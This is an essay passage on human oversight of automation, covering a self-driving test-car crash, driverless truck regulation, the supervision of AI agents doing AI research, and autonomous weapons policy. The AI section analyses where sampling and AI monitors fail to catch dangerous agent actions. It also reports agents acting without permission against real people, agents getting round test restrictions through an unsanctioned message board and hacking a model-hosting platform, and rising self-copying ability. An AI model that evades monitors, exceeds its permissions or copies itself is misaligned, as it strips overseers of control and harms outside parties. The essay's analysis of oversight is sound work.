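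But Vasquez didn't need an alarm to see someone crossing the road. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road and looked up only about a second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers later said she was only listening to it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

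The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for overseeing testing too little, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

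Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure, although they had little control over how it behaved. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The Air France pilots had to fly by hand after the autopilot switched itself off, and much of the public discussion afterwards was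 about their mistakes.

The Tempe crash fits this pattern only partly. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a simple duty, which she neglected for much of the trip, so it would be odd to call her blameless. But she didn't choose the one-second delay, the missing alarm, the disabled brakes or the empty seat beside her, and the people who did faced no criminal charges. In both this case and that of the Detroit officers whose chief blamed them for a bad face match, the people nearest the machine did fail, but their failure drew attention away from earlier decisions by people with more power.

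A law that puts an operator in every truck, as the Teamsters want, also gives the manufacturer somebody to blame in every crash. Legislators could prevent this by making the manufacturer liable for whatever the truck does in autonomous mode, unless the operator caused the crash by interfering. The bills' supporters could reasonably ask for both an operator and this liability rule. Responsibility is easier to trace when nobody is on board. Under California's new rules, a police officer who sees a driverless truck break a traffic law issues a notice to the manufacturer.

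### Help from a distance

Companies that operate trucks without a driver on board still rely on people working remotely. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it can't determine how to continue, for example by confirming that it may go around a fallen tree, but the vehicle still does the driving. A remote driver steers and brakes over a data connection. The DMV now sets training and qualification standards for both roles.

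If a driverless vehicle fails, it has to stop safely by itself. A remote assistant then gets it moving again, so the assistant doesn't have to react within a second to prevent a crash. The vehicle alerts the assistant when it needs help, which avoids most of the problem of staying vigilant on an empty road. But this relies on the vehicle detecting that something is wrong. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

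Many vehicles can also need help at once. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars could cross junctions with dark signals but sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and that the requests had piled up. Trucks with drivers on board wouldn't have had to wait for remote help. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, but this doesn't guarantee that one assistant can deal with every vehicle in a blackout.

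### Easier roads

Regulators can also keep trucks away from the situations that would most need a person. California bans driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, except on direct routes between places such as depots and fuelling stations. The DMV cites the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres. Trucks carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads aren't allowed to drive themselves at all.

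The DMV loosened these limits as it drafted them. When Newsom vetoed AB 2286, he praised a draft that restricted the trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or more. The final rules allow many slower roads. The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies submit their specific routes, after the companies complained that this would be burdensome.

The DMV gained a more flexible power in return. Before the new rules, it could only suspend or revoke permits, and it rarely did. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), it can now respond to problems by cutting a company's fleet, hours or area, or by requiring a driver or support worker in the vehicle under certain conditions. It could, for example, require one company to put people back in its trucks in fog. This power seems to fit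 the evidence better than the bills did, provided the DMV uses it.

### How many miles are enough?

All of this depends on knowing when a truck is safe enough to drive alone. A million test miles sounds like a lot, but serious crashes are rare. In 2022, about 1.8 large trucks were involved in fatal crashes in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the expected number in one million miles is 0.018. A truck ten times as dangerous would have an expected number of 0.18, and its chance of completing the million miles without a fatal crash would be

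*e*^(−0.18) ≈ 84%.

To show with 95% confidence that its trucks are no worse than the human average, a company would need to drive them about 167 million miles (3 / 0.000000018) without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at RAND, used the same reasoning to get 275 million miles for cars. Regulators therefore have to look at more common events, such as minor collisions and hard braking, and at the "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that each company must now submit. Minor events are informative only if they correlate with serious ones, which may not be true of a truck whose software fails in an unfamiliar way.

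The published crash figures don't settle the matter either. According to the Assembly's paper of June 2026, companies had reported 927 crashes of autonomous vehicles nationwide in the previous 12 months. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These counts come without the number of miles driven over the same period, and they don't show who was at fault. In many of the crashes, another driver ran into the back of an autonomous car.

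Waymo's researchers made a better comparison in 2025. In 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. This is strong evidence that a vehicle can drive safely without a person on board, even though it comes from the company. But the comparison covers cars on city streets, and a loaded truck at motorway speed needs much more room to stop.

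The DMV has also stopped collecting some of the evidence on what safety drivers contribute. Companies used to report every time a driver or the system switched off autonomous mode. They now report only takeovers after a system failure, because the DMV decided that the old reports included too many routine precautions to be useful. That criticism is fair, but a driver may also need to take over, as Vasquez failed to do, when the software misjudges a situation and doesn't detect the error. If companies don't count such errors as system failures, the DMV won't learn of these takeovers before it lets the companies remove the driver.

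Even with better data, the DMV would still have to decide how much risk to allow. It may license a truck for commercial use only if the truck poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington points out the rules don't define. Someone could accept a truck that is exactly as safe as the average driver, or insist that it be ten times safer because other road users never agreed to share the road with it. The legislature left that choice to the DMV, which will have to make it when the first company applies to carry freight without a driver.

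## AI agents and AI research: supervising work that outpaces its reviewers

An AI agent pursues a goal by acting, for example by running code or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. One person may have to supervise hundreds of agents working at once, whereas an operator in a self-driving truck watches one vehicle. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour as it drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. If she approves every message, she loses most of the time she hoped to save, but if she only looks at overall patterns now and then, she may not notice that the agent has told a journalist about unpublished results.

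Reviewers also can't always judge the work they see. The research leader would recognise an indiscreet email. But an agent that rewrites part of the software for training an AI model can produce thousands of lines that pass every test, and an experienced engineer may still be unable to tell how the change will affect the model's behaviour. Companies that use AI to develop AI face this problem as well as the problem of speed.

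### AI that helps to build AI

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, says in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If the whole process ran without human intervention, it would amount to "recursive self-improvement". The institute warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure what new models can do and to develop safeguards.

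FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), an essay from an American think tank, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading lab would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, the vast majority of them AI. If a lab had 5,000 employees and 200,000 agents, each employee would have to supervise 40 agents, even if all employees supervised full-time.

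The AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister about this trend on 29 November, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they believe AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but remain "highly uncertain" about it. They also see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

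Part of their evidence concerns hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Over a year, tasks become 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as long with a doubling time of eight months, and 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times as long with one of five months. A longer task isn't always harder to check, but a reviewer retracing the agent's steps has that much more to read.

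The most useful evidence on AI research itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff examined the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 1).

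The estimate relies heavily on a benchmark index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

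Even the lower figures matter for supervision. Suppose a safety review takes three months. If the company improves its models at twice the old rate, the models advance as much during the review as they used to in six months. At 1.4 times the old rate, they advance by about four months' worth. Reviewers who work at their old speed will examine models that are further and further behind the ones in use.

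### Reviewing every action or reviewing a sample

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 agents day and night, and each takes one action a minute, for a total of 1,000 × 60 × 24 = 1,440,000 actions a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour shift, so the lab would need 1,500 reviewers at work every day. If a proper check takes five minutes, it would need 15,000. With a human in the loop, the agents would also have to wait for each approval.

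The lab could instead have five reviewers check a random sample of 4,800 actions, or one in 300. Write *f* for the share of actions that are faulty and *n* for the size of the sample, with *c* again standing for the share of faults that reviewers catch in what they examine. The chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *fc*)^*n*.

If one action in 1,000 is faulty and reviewers recognise half of the faults they see, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one fault on the first day. Sampling therefore lets reviewers discover common kinds of mistakes with little work.

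Reviewing a sample of the agent's actions offers very little protection against a single disastrous one, such as sending the company's model to an outsider. The chance that the sample includes this action is one in 300, and the chance that a reviewer also recognises it is one in 600. Hiring another five reviewers would raise the chance of catching it to one in 300, but the agent would already have sent the model by the time a reviewer saw the action.

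The lab could use a second AI system as a monitor that reads every action and passes suspicious ones to people. Suppose ten actions that day are dangerous, and the monitor flags nine of them along with 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 7,200. Eight reviewers could check all of these, but only about one flag in 800 would be real. Each reviewer would see roughly one dangerous action per shift among hundreds of false alarms, and might start dismissing flags without checking them. The reviewers would almost certainly not find the tenth dangerous action by sampling from the 1.4 million actions the monitor had cleared. To find out how much the monitor misses, the lab would have to plant known faults, as researchers have proposed for testing overseers under the AI Act.

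All these figures are based on the assumption that the danger lies in a single action. Baum and colleagues stress that an agent can also do harm through many small steps, none of which looks serious. The agent that manages the research leader's correspondence might decline one student's request for a meeting, which is reasonable in a busy week, but then decline every student's requests for a whole term. Reviewers can find this pattern only if they sample entire projects or periods. If they can't recognise a fault, *c* is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

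### What financial regulators did about fast machines

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Financial regulators faced the problem of scale earlier, when trading firms began using software that can send thousands of orders a second.

Under the EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm first uses it or substantially updates it, but nobody has to approve each order. The firm must set maximum values and volumes for orders in advance. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds, and the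 firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

Safeguards like these failed at the American brokerage Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its 2013 order against the firm. That day, Knight started using new trading software that its staff had installed on seven servers but not on the eighth, where old code began to send orders without stopping. Within 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Employees trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

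Knight's employees had the authority to stop the software, but they didn't understand the fault in time. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the cause.

AI companies could copy part of this approach. They can measure and set hard limits on an agent's computing power, the number of copies it starts of itself, and its internet access. But an agent can quietly weaken a safety test without exceeding any of these limits, whereas a trading algorithm can do damage only by placing orders, each of which has a price and a size that can be capped.

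### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants governments to agree on common rules for advanced AI through the G20. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, the day after the AISI's letter, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and proposed a "Manchester Compact".

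Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

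The AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host that year's summit on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact there, but has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will be more than five times today's length by the Manchester summit.

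Only the first guardrail deals directly with human supervision, and its wording is very broad. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development. That could mean a person approving each experiment, or a chief executive able to switch off the data centre. The announcement doesn't specify which systems the compact would cover, how quickly a person must be able to step in, who would count as an independent expert, or what would happen to a company or country that broke the rules. The forthcoming standards may answer some of these questions. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so each country would also have to pass its own rules.

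The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is the main obstacle. In a September post quoted by ABC News, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House planned to press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Two days later, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (IANS, 2026) reported that the group had agreed on principles for accelerating innovation and investment. The G20 can therefore agree on technology, but so far it has agreed on a programme almost the opposite of Burnham's. The American position may not be fixed, since *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes divisions within the administration.

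Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists China's own ambitions among the difficulties for Burnham, along with American reservations, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart on AI.

Some of the companies have asked for more than Burnham is proposing. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Yet Perrigo (2026) reports in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive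 Race* that companies that warn about self-improving AI are also working to build it.

In Britain, some people are pressing for an AI law sooner than the government plans. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite calls from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Burnham has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AISI's help with independent evaluations, which they are free to decline.

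### What a binding rule could require

One option is to require a person to approve major steps, such as starting a large training run, connecting agents to the internet or letting a new model take part in the company's own research. A company takes few such steps, so reviewers can give each one far more attention than they could give individual actions. A company that starts twelve large training runs a year, for example, could have ten people examine each for a month. Approval also comes before any harm, and it identifies someone who has to answer for the decision.

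An approver may know little about what they are approving. If agents designed the training run, tested it and wrote the summary, the approver may have to rely entirely on the agents' account. An executive whose competitor is a month behind also has a strong reason to approve the run. And a company can avoid a rule about large runs by dividing the work into several smaller ones. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 proposal, addresses the approver's lack of knowledge. It calls for developers to thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate the process. Developers who took this seriously would sometimes have to slow down until their staff caught up.

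A guaranteed power to stop a project demands less understanding, because someone can use it without knowing exactly what is wrong. It also has little effect on the work until it is used. But someone has to notice a problem first, and a better stop button doesn't reduce the harm an agent does before then. In a cyber test in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Stopping agents may also become harder if they can copy themselves to other computers. In AISI tests of this ability, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute had no evidence at the time of models attempting it spontaneously.

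Baum and colleagues put more weight on limits set in advance. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes down rules, values and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. Afterwards, that person inspects the agent's records and the reasons it gave, and revises the limits for the next round. The research leader might tell her agent never to mention unpublished work and to pass on every message from a journalist. Baum and colleagues regard this as an addition to live supervision, and as arguably compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act.

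This approach works at any speed, and it lets people make the ethical decisions before the agent has to act on them. But nobody can foresee everything. A manager can ask a new employee whether they understand why confidentiality matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. Baum and colleagues point out that a similar conversation with an AI agent may not change how it behaves, so its instructions have to spell out much more. Agents may also evade their limits. Onwurah's letter recounts how several OpenAI agents got around the restrictions of a test in July by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

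Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set an agent's limits must answer for what it does, even if they weren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This would prevent companies from blaming a junior employee who happened to be watching the screen. It is fair only if whoever is held responsible had the power to choose the limits. A research leader who buys a finished product may have little influence over how it interprets her instructions.

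### Does an AI monitor count as human supervision?

Automated monitoring is the only one of these measures that can cover every action. A lab that relies on human reviewers alone must either run far fewer agents or leave most of their work unread. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends tools that detect agents misusing a company's computers, for instance to start unauthorised training runs.

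One objection is that the monitor may share the agent's weaknesses. If a company uses the same model for both, the monitor may well classify an action as harmless whenever the agent does. Two people can also confirm the same false face match, but two copies of a model are more alike than two people. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model as the monitor, or simple software that checks fixed rules. Someone also has to decide how sensitive the monitor should be, which is a value judgement, like setting the bank's threshold for refusing a loan.

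The other objection is that this isn't human supervision at all. In the example above, the monitor cleared about 99.5% of the actions, and no person saw them. Someone at the lab could have stopped any of those actions but had no reason to. Supporters can reply that people also rely on instruments in other kinds of supervision, as when a nurse relies on a heart monitor to raise the alarm instead of feeling a patient's pulse all night.

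The comparison holds if the lab treats its monitor as a hospital treats medical equipment. People would have to choose what the monitor looks for, test it regularly with planted faults, and receive its alerts in time to act. They would then be supervising the agents through the monitor, and a law could reasonably accept that as human supervision. If the monitor only blocks actions automatically and nobody examines its record, it may be an excellent safety device, but a law that counted it as human supervision would make the term meaningless.

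### Outside verification and competition between states

A company that reports on its own supervision has an interest in a good result, so the third guardrail provides for independent checks. One such check added detail to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

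The same case shows how weak voluntary checks can be. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a legitimate concern, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgement. A law could give inspectors a right of access and let them show confidential evidence to a regulator. Enforcing it would take far more inspectors than METR's team, which was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people working at a single company.

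Competition between states is the most common argument against all of these rules, but it is a stronger argument against some than others. If American companies had to wait a month for each approval and Chinese companies didn't, the Americans could lose part of their lead with every training run. A stop button or a monitor requires money and some computing power but needn't delay the research much, so a country could require both without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The 2025 proposal would also require companies to protect their software against theft by people and AI systems, which a government worried about foreign competitors should want anyway.

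Requiring approvals that slow research down would probably take an agreement between countries that each side can check. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical side. Inspectors could probably count the chips in a data centre, but it would be much harder for them to establish whether the people who approve its training runs understand what they are approving.

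## Weapons: human control over the decision to use force

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it finds, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A drone whose pilot picks each target from a video feed isn't autonomous in this sense, even if software does most of the flying. Nobody can reverse a strike, whereas a doctor or a loan officer can sometimes correct a wrong decision. People therefore have to supervise the weapon before it hits its target, and governments disagree about how early and how closely they must do so.

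### Two standards

The British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons in 2013, and many governments and campaigners adopted the phrase. No treaty defines it. Supporters usually mean that a person understands how the weapon behaves, knows the situation they are using it in, limits what it can attack and is accountable for the result.

The US Defense Department instead requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. American diplomats have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement without controlling the weapon by hand. A commander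 who sends a weapon to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley has exercised judgement in this sense, even though the weapon picks the tanks. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so any judgement it reserves for the operator must be human.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control, as most supporters describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Realistic tests and controls that trained operators understand. The weapon must stay within set limits of time and area, or else break off or ask an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. | The weapon's effects must be predictable, and a person must be able to switch it off. Many supporters would forbid weapons designed to target people. |
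| Launch | The commander must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. | A person who knows the situation must set narrow limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes. |
| Target selection | Nobody has to approve the individual target. | Views differ. Some supporters want a person to approve every attack. Others accept a weapon that selects targets within narrow limits while someone supervises it. |

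The two standards agree on missile-defence systems. If a ship's radar picks up a missile 21 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, the crew has 30 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together and a sailor has to approve each interception, that leaves three seconds per missile. Navies therefore use guns such as the American Phalanx, which can fire by itself while the crew watches.

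The directive exempts such supervised defensive weapons from the senior review when they protect crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks. Most supporters of meaningful human control also accept them. The gun fires at missiles, covers a small area around the ship and operates only briefly, so what the crew knew when they switched it on is still true when it fires.

Human supervision can still be poor. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators, who had the authority to overrule it, had learned to trust the software.

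The two standards lead to different conclusions about a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, for example, spends hours searching for enemy radar signals and then dives into the source. Suppose a commander lets such a weapon search 400 square kilometres for two hours. If an enemy crew parked its radar truck beside a hospital after the launch, the weapon would detect the radar but not the hospital.

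The munition isn't a supervised defensive system, so the directive requires the senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for an urgent military need. After that, a commander who follows the law of war may launch the munition without anyone checking the radar's surroundings before the strike. Under meaningful human control, the commander would have to know enough about the whole search area for the full two hours. That is hardly possible for 400 square kilometres, but much easier if the commander limits the search to four square kilometres and ten minutes.

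An operator could also confirm the target over a video link. The directive would then treat the munition as semi-autonomous and require no senior review. But an enemy can jam the link, which is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. The directive bars a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact from choosing new targets, so jamming could make the munition useless.

### What the UN talks produced

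Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent the three years to September 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) would have banned autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would have required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other autonomous weapons. It said states should keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, restrict where and how long they operate, and make sure someone can deactivate them in time. It also said states should take measures against automation bias, which the Patriot cases suggest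 is a real danger.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final version by consensus. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without intervention by its human operator. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair explained that what matters is what the weapon can do, not what its designer intended. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have selected and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon that an officer sends against one known column of tanks may therefore fall outside the definition, while one that searches for any tanks falls within it.

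The definition may be too broad in another respect. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that it covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together". In a military network, the sensor that finds a target can change from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not a weapon might therefore count as part of one, and need a legal review, merely because it could contribute to a strike.

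The bigger disagreement was about what human control requires. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the final week of talks, urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye stated for the record that the proposed wording, "control and human judgment", set no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Austria complained afterwards, according to the transcripts in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes, an approach under which the agreement would hardly restrict anyone.

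The review conference in November had to decide whether to turn this text into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

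On 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. The experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and the Brazilian ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules, or at least negotiations on them, by the end of 2026.

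Russia is right that the law of war applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions and refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. But these rules set no specific limit on how large an area a loitering munition may search, or for how long. Two lawyers could disagree about whether they permit the commander's 400-square-kilometre search area. A treaty could set clearer limits, but one that merely required "appropriate" control would not resolve that disagreement.

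Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2023, according to the ICRC (2024), 164 states supported Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it and for another in 2024, but against the one in 2025. These resolutions aren't binding, but the Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty for states to join. It did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. But such a treaty binds only the countries that join. If the United States and Russia rejected it, the treaty could still discourage other countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it wouldn't restrain two of the leading developers.

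### Nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no legal force and no means of verification. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 the US Congress stated in an annual defence law that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

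Governments give up little by promising to keep nuclear launches under human control. A launch is a single decision with enormous consequences, and a country with missiles on submarines can retaliate even after an attack, so it gains little from letting a machine respond within seconds. An automatic response is more useful for a ship's gun, because each decision to fire has smaller consequences and the ship may not survive an attack to fire back.

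The statement also covers only the decision itself. A president might have a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and an AI system could have produced both the warning and the list of options. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. A president who sees only a confident summary would have no such grounds for doubt, much like the executive who approves a training run based on the agents' own account of it.

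### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US military and Anthropic disagreed over contract limits on autonomous weapons. The military was using Anthropic's models on classified networks and wanted permission to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company let a deadline pass on 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

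Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled who should set limits on the military's use of AI.

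The two sides were closer on the weapons themselves than one might expect from the conflict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. A sufficiently reliable model would remove this technical objection. The department said it didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement either. It objected to having the matter decided by a private company rather than by law and the department's own policies.

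The department's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy that the department can change without asking Congress. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline, published part of its contract. The published text bars the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those policies as they stood at the time. Even then, the directive didn't require anyone to approve each target, so the clause probably prohibits much less than it seems.

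### Who answers for a wrongful death?

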